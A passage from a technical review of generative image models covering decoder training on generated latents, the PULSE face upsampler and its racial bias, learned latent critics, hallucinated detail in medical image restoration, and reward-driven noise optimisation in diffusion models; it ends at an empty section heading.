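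They attribute this to directions that lead off the data manifold. Real latents vary along relatively few directions, so training on clean latents doesn't teach the decoder to ignore movement along the others. In a small experiment, they embedded two-dimensional data in spaces of up to 128 dimensions, trained a diffusion model there, and decoded its samples using a formula with adjustable sensitivity to the extra directions. The number of dimensions made little difference at zero sensitivity, but at high sensitivity, samples from the 128-dimensional space lost their structure.

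The paper's explanation is that small errors accumulate over many directions. But its formula gives each direction less weight as the number of directions grows, so errors of the same size in every direction would have about the same total effect however many directions there are. The diffusion model probably also made larger errors per direction in the larger space.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the decoder with noise of varying strength, which changed the PSNR as follows.

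| Decoder training | Clean latents | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 32.32 | 17.72 | 13.68 |
| Noise fixed at 0.1 | 25.45 | 23.56 | 19.98 |
| Noise between 0 and 0.2 | 30.91 | 23.78 | 21.61 |

Varying the strength preserved most of the detail in clean latents, whereas a fixed strength lost much of it. With the fixed strength, the decoder was never trained on clean latents, so it could not learn to use their finest details.

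Generation FID was worse with the more detailed latents. With a generator of the same design, trained for the same number of passes over the data, Liu and colleagues report 2.42 without guidance, while Zheng and colleagues report 1.51 with their less detailed latents. The encoders and some test settings also differ, so the extra detail may not be the only cause.

### Training the decoder on generated latents

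A generator's errors probably favour some directions over others, unlike random noise, which spreads in every direction. Training the decoder on the generator's own outputs would expose it to those errors, but a generated latent has no original photograph to compare with the decoded image.

As a compromise, Fang and colleagues used latents partway between reconstruction and generation. They trained the decoder to recover the source photograph from latents at noise levels between 0.25 and 0.45, where the link to that photograph is still strong, and left the encoder and generator unchanged. Generation FID without guidance fell from 16.41 to 12.41 for the smallest iMF generator and from 9.41 to 7.61 for the largest.

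Part of the gain comes from further training alone. In a separate test, the researchers trained each decoder at one fixed noise level. For the smallest generator, training on ordinary encoded latents lowered FID from 16.41 to 15.27, and training at the best noise level, 0.5, lowered it to 11.58. About a quarter of the improvement therefore did not depend on the generator's errors. The rest came with worse reconstruction. At a noise level of 0.5, reconstruction FID was 1.20, compared with 0.73 for the original decoder and 0.58 after the same training on encoded latents. At 0.6, generation FID began to rise again because the latents no longer matched their photographs well enough for the decoder to learn from them.

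Two later methods use fully generated latents. They need no matching photographs because they compare whole sets of images. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) trains the decoder to minimise the FID formula directly, using features from Inception and two other networks. *Latent Prior GANs* (Shu, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) trains the decoder against a discriminator and combines this with the matched latents from the path between reconstruction and generation.

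The table shows FID with guidance before and after each kind of training. The starting values differ slightly because the test settings do.

| Decoder training | Smallest iMF generator | Largest iMF generator |
|---|---|---|
| Partly generated latents, matched photographs | 3.47 → 3.01 | 1.80 → 1.61 |
| Generated latents, FID formula | 3.49 → 1.65 | 1.81 → 1.14 |
| Generated latents, discriminator, plus matched photographs | 3.47 → 2.14 | 1.80 → 1.51 |

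The second method has the lowest FID, but it also trains on FID. A fairer test uses networks that played no part in the training. The October study measured the same kind of distance with three such networks for 11 generators. The distance fell for all 11 with DINOv2 and CLIP, but rose for five of them with ConvNeXt. The decoder had therefore improved on more than the measure it was trained on, but not on every measure.

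That study also includes the most direct test of whether the type of latent matters. The researchers repeated the training with the same objective but used encoded latents instead of generated ones. For the smallest iMF generator, FID fell only from 3.49 to 3.27, whereas training on generated latents lowered it to 1.65. This supports the view that a decoder needs to be trained on the kind of latents it will receive. But unfamiliar latents may not have caused all the damage, because a decoder trained on generated latents can also learn to compensate for the generator's consistent errors. For example, if generated latents tended to produce slightly dark pictures, the decoder could learn to brighten them.

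The loss of detail varied widely. For the largest iMF generator, training on the FID formula lowered the PSNR of reconstructions only from 27.61 to 27.15. For VAR-d20, a generator that builds images from discrete codes, PSNR fell from 24.37 to 19.48, so the squared error tripled. Someone who only generates new images may not mind, but an editing program has to encode and decode a user's photograph, and the lost detail would show.

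Training with a discriminator can also introduce errors. Shu and colleagues found that without matched photographs, the decoder sometimes changed the content or layout of an image. They trained it on latents generated with guidance, which improved FID when guidance was used. Without guidance, FID for the smallest generator rose from 16.58 to 19.43, so the decoder had become worse at handling latents from a different sampling setting. Adding matched photographs lowered it to 13.39. The earlier method, trained on latents generated without guidance, reached 12.21 in the same test. A decoder adapted to one generator and one guidance scale may therefore need retraining when either changes, while a decoder trained on random noise is not tied to any generator.

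Largely the same researchers developed all three methods, and no other group has yet repeated the results. They tested the methods on ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, so the size of the benefit for text-to-image systems is unknown. The visible improvements were finer detail, better texture and fewer artefacts. The researchers did not count structural errors such as extra fingers. If the latent depicts a sixth finger, a more reliable decoder will probably draw it more clearly.

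### Moving the latents instead

Retraining the generator moves the latents towards the region the decoder was trained on, but this worked badly in a comparison by Shu and colleagues. The smallest iMF generator started with an FID of 3.47, and training only the generator raised it to 3.91. Adversarial training of the decoder alone lowered it to 2.14, and training both parts gave 2.40.

Training on the FID formula gave the opposite ranking. An earlier method that trained the largest iMF generator this way reached an FID of 0.76, against 1.14 when only the decoder changed. Training the generator took an estimated 1,489 hours on a single H100 processor, while training the decoder took about 4.5. When the October study adapted the decoder to this improved generator, FID worsened from 0.76 to 0.78, but a combined score over six networks improved by 10%. Adapting the decoder can therefore still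 help after the generator has improved.

Liu and colleagues did not retrain the generator, but added a little Gaussian noise to the latent after the last sampling step, before decoding it. Their decoder had been trained on noisy latents, so the added noise hides small errors in the generated latent among random variations that the decoder has learned to ignore. FID fell as the noise increased to a standard deviation of about 0.08 and then rose slightly. The images also became smoother, because the decoder discards real fine detail along with the errors.

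## Face upsampling with the search confined to a sphere of latents

Instead of retraining the decoder to handle unfamiliar latents, one can exclude those latents from the search. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presents a program from Duke University that sharpens tiny pictures of faces while confining its search to a sphere of latents. The program turned faces of 16 by 16 pixels into portraits of 1,024 by 1,024. The portraits looked real and matched their inputs when shrunk, but they showed people who do not exist.

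### The downscaling loss

Many large pictures shrink to the same small one. A colour image of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, while the portrait has more than 3.1 million, so each input value fixes little more than the average of a 64-by-64 block. Earlier programs were trained to minimise the squared pixel difference from the original photograph. The best output by that measure is the average of all the faces that fit the input, weighted by how common they are, which is blurry even when each of those faces is sharp.

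Menon and colleagues gave up on recovering the original. PULSE looks for any realistic face that shrinks to the input. Let G be the generator of a GAN, z a GAN code, DS the shrinking operation and I the input. The downscaling loss is

‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ₚᵖ

which for p = 2 is the sum of the squared differences. The search starts from a random code and follows the gradient of this loss, changing z and leaving the generator as it is. It succeeds if the loss falls to 0.001 or less. The generator is StyleGAN, which researchers at NVIDIA trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs from Flickr. One search takes 100 steps, or about five seconds on a single graphics processor.

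### Why a sphere

The downscaling loss depends only on the shrunken image, so the search can move to any code that improves the match. Each StyleGAN code is a list of 512 numbers, and during training StyleGAN received only randomly drawn codes. Given a code unlike those, it may produce an image that isn't a face.

Earlier work had tried to prevent this by adding a penalty proportional to ‖z‖², which is the negative log density of a Gaussian up to a constant. The penalty pulls codes towards zero and so away from the typical shell, where almost all random codes lie. Menon and colleagues replaced it with a fixed length, √d for a code of d numbers, or about 22.6 for 512. A projection enforces the rule during the search:

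z ← √d · z / ‖z‖

This corrects the code's length and keeps its direction. But the rule removes only one of 512 degrees of freedom, and the sphere still contains vectors that look nothing like noise, such as one with all its length in a single coordinate.

The published portraits come from a looser version of the method. Searching the original sphere worked poorly, because too few of its codes gave faces that shrank to the input. Simple counting may explain part of this, since 511 free numbers had to reproduce 768 values. StyleGAN passes each code through a small mapping network and feeds identical copies of the result to 18 layers. PULSE lets the 18 copies differ, which gives the search 9,216 numbers to adjust. It confines the copies to a sphere as well, after a transformation that makes the mapping network's outputs roughly spherical, and adds a penalty for disagreement between them:

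Σ θ(vᵢ, vⱼ)²

Here θ is the angle between two copies, and the sum runs over all 153 pairs. The method uses 18 differing vectors, which StyleGAN did not receive in training, so it can make realistic outputs likely but cannot guarantee them, although the paper's abstract claims it does.

Menon and colleagues did not measure how much the sphere helps. The closest evidence concerns StyleGAN's other input, random noise that adds fine detail such as individual hairs. When they let the search adjust this noise freely, the noise vectors left their shell and the images became unrealistic. A Gaussian penalty instead drove the vectors towards zero, where StyleGAN produces smooth faces without detail. Loosening the limits on the codes any further also usually gave distorted faces or pictures of something else. They give no counts, but these failures are what one would expect from the typical shell.

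### Ratings and pixel errors

To compare PULSE with other programs, the researchers enlarged celebrity portraits from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels, the most that the competing programs could handle. Forty people rated the quality of 240 images from 1 to 5. The table also gives two measures of closeness to the original photograph, PSNR and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Nearest-neighbour and bicubic enlargement are simple formulas without a neural network.

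| Method | Mean rating | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 3.74 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Nearest-neighbour | 1.01 | 21.78 | 0.51 |
| Bicubic | 1.34 | 23.40 | 0.63 |
| FSRNet | 2.77 | 25.93 | 0.74 |
| FSRGAN | 2.92 | 24.55 | 0.66 |
| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 | 0.55 |

Raters scored PULSE's images close to the real photographs and far above those of the other programs. Yet its squared pixel error was about 2.5 times that of FSRNet and 1.4 times that of bicubic enlargement. Menon and colleagues put the pixel measures in an appendix and call them irrelevant to a method that doesn't try to recover the original. That criticism is fair with respect to blur, since these measures reward blurry averages. But the raters judged only how good each picture looked, so the evaluation didn't test whether the face belonged to the right person.

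At full size, PULSE's portraits scored 2.47 on NIQE, an automatic measure of naturalness for which lower is better, while the original photographs scored 3.90. Because the invented faces scored better than the photographs they stand in for, NIQE can't be used to measure accuracy.

### The Obama image

In June 2020 an easy-to-run version of the code spread online. A user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)...* (2020), pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came back looking white. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that Robert Osazuwa Ness saw the same skew when he ran the code on photographs of himself and Ocasio-Cortez.

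PULSE's developers acknowledged on the project's page that it produced white faces much more often than others, and wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset". They then added a section to the paper on four possible causes.

The sphere itself was one possible cause, because a fixed radius would exclude people of colour if their latent codes in StyleGAN had unusual lengths. Changing the radius made no apparent difference. Starting the search from many random points didn't either, though it should have helped if suitable faces were on the sphere and the search was missing them.

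Failed searches can't explain a skew towards white faces, because white people had the second-lowest success rate of any group. The researchers tested PULSE on FairFace, a collection with a more even mix of people, using 100 pictures per subgroup and five attempts at each picture. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of white people and between 87.0% and 90.2% of people in the other five groups. However, the test counted any match as a success, including a white face for a Black person.

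That left StyleGAN, whose generated faces were 72.6% white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian in an analysis by Joni Salminen and colleagues that Menon and colleagues cite. The revised paper also includes a model card, a standard summary of a system's uses and limits. The card describes the face version of PULSE as purely an art project and unsuitable for identifying anyone.

The revision mentions another fault in the first public code, which returned its last attempt even when that attempt, once shrunk, did not match the input within the tolerance. Some of the faces that circulated may therefore have failed the program's own test, but none of the accounts establishes whether Obama's did.

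### Data, method or use

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the image by writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Kurenkov, 2020), published in The Gradient, traces the argument that followed. Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, objected that biased datasets don't account for all the harms of machine learning. LeCun replied that he had meant only this case, where he thought the data was clearly the cause.

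The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search. He ran his own search on the same StyleGAN from different starting points and got more varied faces for the same pixelated picture of Obama. This conflicts with the developers' report that new starting points had no effect. Neither side published counts, and Klingemann told The Verge that a few samples can't settle the matter.

A third possible cause, besides the data and the search, is the generator itself. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and Tom White pointed to mode collapse, in which a GAN stops producing some of the kinds of image in its training set. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) supports a mild form of this. It measured how far the split between Black and other faces was from even, where zero means an even split. The score was 0.576 for FFHQ, the training set, and 0.603 for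 the output of StyleGAN2, the successor to PULSE's generator. For Asian faces, the score rose from 0.279 to 0.319. The generator amplified the imbalance, but most of it was already in the training photographs.

The clearest test separating the effect of the training data from that of the search method used pictures of cats and dogs. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats and ran PULSE on shrunken pictures of both. It turned 80% of the cats into dogs and 2% of the dogs into cats. When the training proportions were reversed, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and 1% of the cats into dogs. The search method was the same both times, so the training data determined which animal PULSE more often turned into the other.

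The size of the error is another matter. Jalal and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule. Suppose the most cat-like blurred picture is only twice as probable for a cat as for a dog. With 80% dogs, the probability that it shows a dog is still

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program that always picks the more likely animal will therefore never draw a cat, even though cats make up 20% of the data. PULSE doesn't compute such probabilities, so the argument applies to it only loosely, but its errors were nearly as lopsided.

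Their remedy is posterior sampling, which draws a face at random from all those that fit the input, in proportion to their probability. For the picture above, it would draw a dog two times in three and a cat otherwise. Over many pictures, it turns as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats. In a population with 80% dogs, PULSE's error rates would turn 16% of all pictures from cat to dog and only 1.6% from dog to cat. That tenfold difference is a fair measure of how much the method added to the imbalance in the data.

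With posterior sampling, however, a cat is four times as likely as a dog to come out wrong, because there are equal numbers of errors in each direction and four times as many dogs. Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group is a majority and the input can't fully distinguish it from the rest, no method can both preserve the groups' proportions and give every group the same error rate. For two groups, they can equalise the error rates by giving the groups equal weight in the generator and then sampling from the posterior. This requires changing both the data and the method.

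Other critics thought the technical argument missed the point. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that failing to test the program on people of color was negligent, and that research sets norms for the products that follow. Vidushi Marda called for rethinking the institutions that build such systems rather than diversifying the datasets. Fabian Offert argued against the application itself in Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*. Duke's announcement had said the system could not identify people, but Offert expected the police to use it for that anyway.

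### A matching face of the wrong person

Offert's objection would still apply if the bias were completely corrected. If PULSE drew faces from a balanced generator by exact posterior sampling, Obama's picture would yield a Black man more often, but the man would still not be Obama, because a vast number of faces are compatible with the picture's 768 numbers.

PULSE was built for two of the three meanings of "in bounds". The sphere keeps the output similar to the training data, and the downscaling loss enforces a stated rule, that the output must match the input when downscaled. Someone who uploads a blurred photograph usually wants the third, a picture of the person in it. Neither constraint identifies that person, and tightening them would not help, because countless other faces also satisfy the rule. The search stops at whichever of these faces it reaches first.

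The constraint can even hide the problem. Menon and colleagues found that PULSE coped well with inputs damaged by noise or motion blur, because the generator can produce only clean faces. For the same reason, it gave a lifelike human face to the hero of the video game *Doom*, although there is no photograph of him to recover. A bicubic enlargement of Obama's picture is visibly blurred, so viewers can tell that detail is missing, but they can't tell this from the sharp portrait.

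### Pulling codes towards their average

The truncation trick, a much more common restriction on GAN codes, doesn't involve an input picture. StyleGAN's version acts on w, the vector that the mapping network produces from a random code:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of w over many random codes, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every code gives the same average face. A value in between multiplies the distance between any two vectors by ψ and their variance by ψ², so ψ = 0.7 keeps 49% of the variance. Moving vectors toward the average improves image quality, because vectors far from it are rare in training and the generator therefore tends to draw them badly.

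Zhao and Schwing (2026), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, place the trick in a long series of methods that give up variety for fidelity, the latest of which is guidance. They describe the other common version, which draws the random code from a normal distribution with its tails cut off. If every coordinate must lie between -1 and 1, a code of 512 numbers has a typical length of about 12.2, far inside the sphere of radius 22.6.

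Truncation looks like the mistake that PULSE avoids. StyleGAN partly escapes this problem because it truncates w, whose distribution need not form a shell around zero. For GANs that truncate the random code itself, the problem is real, and truncation works only as far as the generator happens to respond smoothly to codes shorter than those it was trained on. A shorter code can still produce a more typical image, even though the code itself is less typical.

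Truncation would probably have made PULSE's bias worse, because it pulls every latent code towards the average. In a generator whose faces are 72.6% white, that average lies closer to the majority, so truncation reduces the share of rarer groups first.

### A learned test of realism

The region where a decoder works well may not be as simple in shape as a sphere or the area around an average, as the scattered prior holes in VAEs show. In *Latent Constraints*, Engel, Hoffman and Roberts (2017) trained a network to recognise that region instead of assuming its shape.

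They began with a VAE tuned to reconstruct celebrity faces sharply, so random latents gave bizarre images. Discarding the bad ones was not an option, because the chance of drawing a good one was, in their words, "astronomically small". They then trained a second network, called a critic, to tell the latents of real photographs from random ones. If q(z) is the density of the encoded photographs and p(z) that of the prior, an ideal critic trained on equal numbers of each outputs

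D(z) = q(z) / (q(z) + p(z))

so a high value means that z is much more typical of encoded photographs than of random draws.

Random draws are too easy to reject, however, so a critic trained only on them learns a loose boundary. Engel and colleagues therefore added harder examples during training. They moved random latents by gradient steps until the current critic accepted them, then trained the critic to reject those too. To generate an image, they either moved a random latent in the same way until the critic accepted it or trained another network, the actor, to make the move in one step.

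The actor can succeed by moving every latent to the same good point. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the distance moved, with a larger penalty in the directions that the VAE uses most. They tested the penalty while requesting attributes such as glasses or blond hair. Without it, a separate classifier found the requested attributes 94.2% of the time, and the average squared movement was 80.7. With it, the classifier found them 92.8% of the time, the average squared movement fell to 17.0, and the faces were more varied. The same classifier scored only 93.6% on real photographs, so the unpenalised actor was probably exaggerating the attributes.

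The distance penalty also helps preserve identity. When Engel and colleagues edited a real person's photograph by taking small gradient steps from its latent, the result still looked like that person. An actor without the penalty produced the right attributes, but on somebody else's face. PULSE could not use this safeguard because it has no latent of the true face to stay close to.

A learned test is only as strict as its training. The researchers judged the realism of images by eye and did not report how many still looked wrong. They did count failures when they tested a stated rule on a VAE that generates melodies. Moving latents to satisfy a critic for the key of C major raised the share of melodies entirely in that key from 0.43% to 70.8%, so 29.2% still broke the rule.

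### False detail in photographs and medical scans

Programs that sharpen images have improved greatly since PULSE, but they still have to invent what the input lacks. In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) shrank 90 ordinary photographs to 128 by 128 pixels and restored them to 512 by 512 with six recent generative methods. Two hundred people compared the 540 results with the originals and rated how much content had changed, ignoring blur and noise. Standard measures barely tracked these ratings, with rank correlations of 0.16 for PSNR, 0.01 for SSIM and −0.01 for MUSIQ, which scores visual quality without using the original. The best standard measure reached 0.28.

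Ryou and colleagues did better with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The model writes questions and answers about the original and restored images, such as what a sign reads, then calculates how strongly each image supports the answers written for the other. Questions about the original are used to detect lost content, and questions about the restored image are used to detect additions. The score correlated at 0.62 with the human ratings.

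In medicine, an invented detail can look like disease. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* shows a PET scan in which AI noise removal created false lesions. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration measured such errors in CT scans that they had shrunk fourfold and restored with two GAN-based programs. One restored image showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one. Another showed air in place of fat. Radiologists look for air in the wrong place because it can be serious.

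Their test compares small patches of the restored and original scans at each level of detail, from coarse shapes to fine edges. It flags a patch if the two scans stop matching at too coarse a level. The researchers set that limit using examples of false structures they had marked after consulting a medical officer. The table gives results for 188 images, or 12,032 patches.

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | Flagged patches |
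|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 33.85 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| SRGAN | 36.74 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| SR-WGAN | 39.93 | 0.970 | 4.2% |

SR-WGAN had less than half the squared error of SRGAN but more flagged patches, 502 compared with 451. Kc and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual measures miss local errors, though they add that false alarms may explain the increase. All the test images came from one patient, as did the examples used to set the limit, so a difference of 51 patches is weak evidence about the two programs in general.

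The test flags missing detail as well as false detail, so it flagged more than a third of the bicubic patches even though bicubic enlargement invents no anatomy. The 3.7% and 4.2% are therefore not rates of invented structures. The comparison between kinds of scan is more informative. Flagged patches rose from 451 to 787 when SRGAN processed scans with a sharper texture than those in its training set, and the false indentations in one sharp scan largely disappeared in the smooth version of the same scan.

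Both this test and the one by Ryou and colleagues need the original image for comparison. They can help a developer choose between programs, but a radiologist who has only the restored scan can't use them.

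## Optimising the starting noise for a reward

PULSE searched for a GAN code whose image matched a small photograph. The same kind of search can find images that score highly on any measure, and in a diffusion model it usually adjusts the starting noise. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, developed a version that later work often uses as a baseline. The score comes from a reward function, which can be a simple formula, such as average pixel brightness, or a reward model, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. The search can produce images outside the data distribution even though it never changes the generator's weights.

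### How the search works

Once all the random numbers are fixed, the sampler is an ordinary function M that turns a noise vector z into an image. Direct noise optimisation looks for the z that gives the highest reward r(M(z)). It starts from a random Gaussian vector, generates the image and computes the reward. It then traces the reward back through every sampling step to find out how a small change in each noise value would affect it, and updates the noise:

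z ← z + ℓ · ∇r(M(z))

Here ℓ is the step size. The program repeats this for each new image, often for 50 steps or more.

Tang and colleagues use a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of 50 steps, and they optimise both this noise and the starting noise. Each noise vector in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, so the search adjusts about 836,000 numbers in total. This search raised the reward faster than a search over the starting noise alone, which is unsurprising because the deterministic sampler is a special case in which the starting noise determines all the later vectors.

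They also prove that the average reward rises at every step. If the gradient of r(M(z)) changes by at most L per unit of distance, and ℓ is below 2/L, each step raises the average reward by at least (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) times the average squared length of the gradient. The theorem covers only the reward, so it does not guarantee that the image stays realistic.

Some rewards, such as the size of an image after JPEG compression, have no gradient. For these, the program changes the noise slightly, generates new images and estimates a gradient from their rewards. Randomly changing the pixels directly worked badly for a reward model that predicts how attractive people find an image, because such models are reliable only for realistic images.

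### Why the images leave the support

In a two-dimensional example, Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre. They then rewarded closeness to the point (1.4, 1.4), which is about 1.98 from the centre and 0.78 from the nearest point on the ring. After 1,000 steps, every sample had left the ring.

The model had learned to turn randomly drawn noise into points on the ring. Some noise vectors are so improbable that training never includes anything like them, and the network's output for them can be badly wrong. Random sampling almost never draws these vectors, but gradient ascent moves towards them whenever the resulting errors increase the reward.

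A milder search, called best-of-N, generates N images from random noise and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each image has probability p of showing some fault, the chosen image has that fault with probability at most N · p, whatever the reward function. With 300 images, a one-in-a-billion fault has at most a three-in-ten-million chance of appearing in the chosen image. Gradient ascent has no such limit, because it does not choose among random draws. *CARINOX* (2025) combines the two approaches by sampling several starting vectors and refining them with gradients.

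In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" and rewarded brightness. After 50 steps, the duck was white. They count this image as off-distribution, which is correct relative to images that match the prompt. But a white duck is ordinary among photographs in general, so the image resembles the training data even though it isn't what the user asked for.

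They distinguish images that leave the support of the training data from images that stay within it but exploit a flaw in the reward function. Researchers call both problems reward hacking. Restricting the noise can at best prevent the first, since an image that exploits such a flaw may come from ordinary noise.

### Length and other statistics of noise

A vector of 16,384 ones has a length of exactly 128, the square root of its dimension, so it lies on the typical shell and satisfies the sphere constraint used in PULSE. Yet it is nothing like Gaussian noise, in which about half the values are negative. The probability that 16,384 random Gaussian values are all positive is about 10⁻⁴⁹³².

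Tang and colleagues test more than the length. They divide z into m short pieces z₁, z₂ and so on, each with k numbers, and use k = 2 by default. They then calculate two quantities:

M₁ = ‖(1/m) · Σᵢ zᵢ‖

M₂ = ‖(1/m) · Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

The first is the length of the average piece. The second measures how far the values depart from having variance 1 and no correlation with one another, where I is the identity matrix. For Gaussian noise, both should be close to zero. Standard inequalities limit the probability of values as large as those observed:

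p₁ = 2 · exp(−m · M₁² / (2k))

p₂ = 2 · exp(−m · (√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m))² / 2)

A result above 1 counts as 1, and the bracket in p₂ counts as 0 if it is negative.

For the vector of ones, every piece is (1, 1), so M₁ is √2, while Gaussian noise of this size usually gives an M₁ below 0.03. With m = 8,192, p₁ is below 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁸. M₂ is 1, so p₂ is below 10⁻²⁸². The test therefore rejects this vector. It also rejects the zero vector, which passes the first check because its mean is correct but fails the second because its values have no variance.

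The search then maximises the reward plus a penalty term:

r(M(z)) + γ · average of (log p₁ + log p₂)

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over random reorderings of the numbers in z. Gaussian noise is equally probable in any order, so a vector that doesn't look like Gaussian noise after reordering is suspect in its original order too.

Random reordering also makes the penalty miss some patterns. For example, sorting the values of ordinary Gaussian noise from lowest to highest makes them change smoothly across the image. The result is obviously not noise, but it has the right length, mean and variance, and shuffling it gives ordinary Gaussian noise again.

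Later penalties use the frequency spectrum to detect such patterns. On average, Gaussian noise has the same power at every spatial frequency, whereas a smooth gradient has most of its power at low frequencies. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) penalises noise whose spectrum or moments, such as the mean and variance, differ from those expected of Gaussian noise. According to *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026), the spectral penalty reduces spatial correlations more effectively than the penalty of Tang and colleagues. The 2026 paper also uses the spectrum to define the noise vectors allowed in its own search.

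### Results with and without the penalty

Tang and colleagues tried to provoke failures by choosing rewards that contradict the prompt, rewarding brightness for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken". They averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout on two separate measures. In pairs of images with almost the same reward, the animals were more likely to keep the requested colour when the search had used the penalty.

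The comparison at equal reward matters because any method that slows the search would look safer after a fixed number of steps. But both measures of the match test whether the image fits the prompt, not whether it looks like a real photograph, so a black rabbit with corrupted fur could still score well.

The penalty made less difference for three reward models trained on human judgements: Aesthetic Score, HPS v2 and PickScore. Tang and colleagues optimised one at a time and used the other two to check quality. Optimising Aesthetic Score without the penalty lowered the other two scores. Adding the penalty prevented this, and Aesthetic Score rose about as fast. The noise became improbable much more slowly than in the brightness tests, perhaps because an attractive picture of a rabbit can still match the prompt.

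The next table compares noise optimisation with the penalty to best-of-N and two ways of fine-tuning the generator. DDPO uses reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward's value, while AlignProp uses the reward's gradient to adjust the weights. All times are for a single A800 processor.

| Method | Computing time | Aesthetic Score | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 seconds per image | 5.367 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
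| Best-of-N | 10 minutes per image | 6.531 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| Noise optimisation | 3 minutes per image | 7.202 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| Noise optimisation | 5 minutes per image | 8.587 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| DDPO | About 56 hours, once | 7.180 | 0.287 | Not reported |
| AlignProp | About 12 hours, once | 8.940 | 0.330 | Not reported |

Five minutes of noise optimisation nearly matches AlignProp, so someone who wants only a few images can skip fine-tuning. After about 144 images, though, the optimisation has taken as long as AlignProp's training. The table lists only the rewards that each method optimised, so a high value may reflect either better images or better exploitation of the reward model.

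### Restricting the image instead of the noise

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that no restriction on the noise can be sufficient, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. They ran direct noise optimisation with its penalty and still found failures. With the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and Aesthetic Score as the reward, the search produced a high-scoring image with no fly. When they rewarded darkness, images became almost completely black, and a white cat named in the prompt disappeared.

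Their method instead penalises the difference between the images that the new noise z produces and those that the original noise z₀ produces. Ideally, the search would minimise

−r(x₀) + β · KL[p(x₀ | z) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀)]

where x₀ is the finished image and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this KL divergence directly for images of realistic size, so they replace it with a sum over the sampling steps:

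Σₜ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²)

Here s is the model's score and σₜ² is the noise variance at step t.

The substitute is zero whenever two images have scores of the same length, even if the images are completely different. Unlike a KL divergence, it can also be negative, which happens when the new scores are longer. The experiments also optimise the noise at every step, which leaves nothing random, so each z gives one image rather than a distribution. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain why the method works.

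People preferred its images to those from direct noise optimisation in 80.3% of comparisons, although its average rewards were lower. Some of the improvement may come from optimising less. Stopping direct noise optimisation earlier would help test this.

Two random draws of starting noise usually give very different images, and both can be good, so a large change in the image doesn't indicate an error. Requiring the image to stay near the original is stricter than requiring it to stay within the support, and may exclude good images that the user would have preferred.

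### Fine-tuning with a divergence penalty

Fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so the risk of over-optimisation extends to every image it later produces. The usual safeguard is a penalty for departing from the original model. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

average reward under p − λ · KL[p ‖ p₀]

where p₀ is the original model's distribution and λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is known exactly:

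p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ)

An image that the original model never produces still has zero probability, but one it produces very rarely can become common if its reward is high enough. For example, an image a million times rarer than another becomes equally common if its reward is higher by λ · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8λ. Unusual images are therefore still possible under the penalty, but they need extra reward to become common, and a smaller λ reduces the amount they need.

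This form of the penalty also preserves variety, because it compares whole distributions. A model that produced only one excellent picture per prompt would diverge greatly from the original. Noise optimisation works on one image at a time and has no equivalent safeguard, though its random starting points provide some variety.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty slows reward hacking but may not prevent it. Training with the penalty took longer to reach a given reward, but the images at that reward had much the same faults as those from training without it. The model settled into a few styles and colours when rewards were based on human preferences, while backgrounds disappeared and the same structures recurred with rewards that a program can check.

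Of all distributions with the same average reward, the ideal solution above is the closest to the original model. If the faults are similar at equal reward, the reward model may be more to blame than the distance from the original model, since even the closest distribution with a high reward would produce bad images. Poor optimisation could also contribute, because training only approximates the ideal solution.

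### Over-optimisation in recent systems

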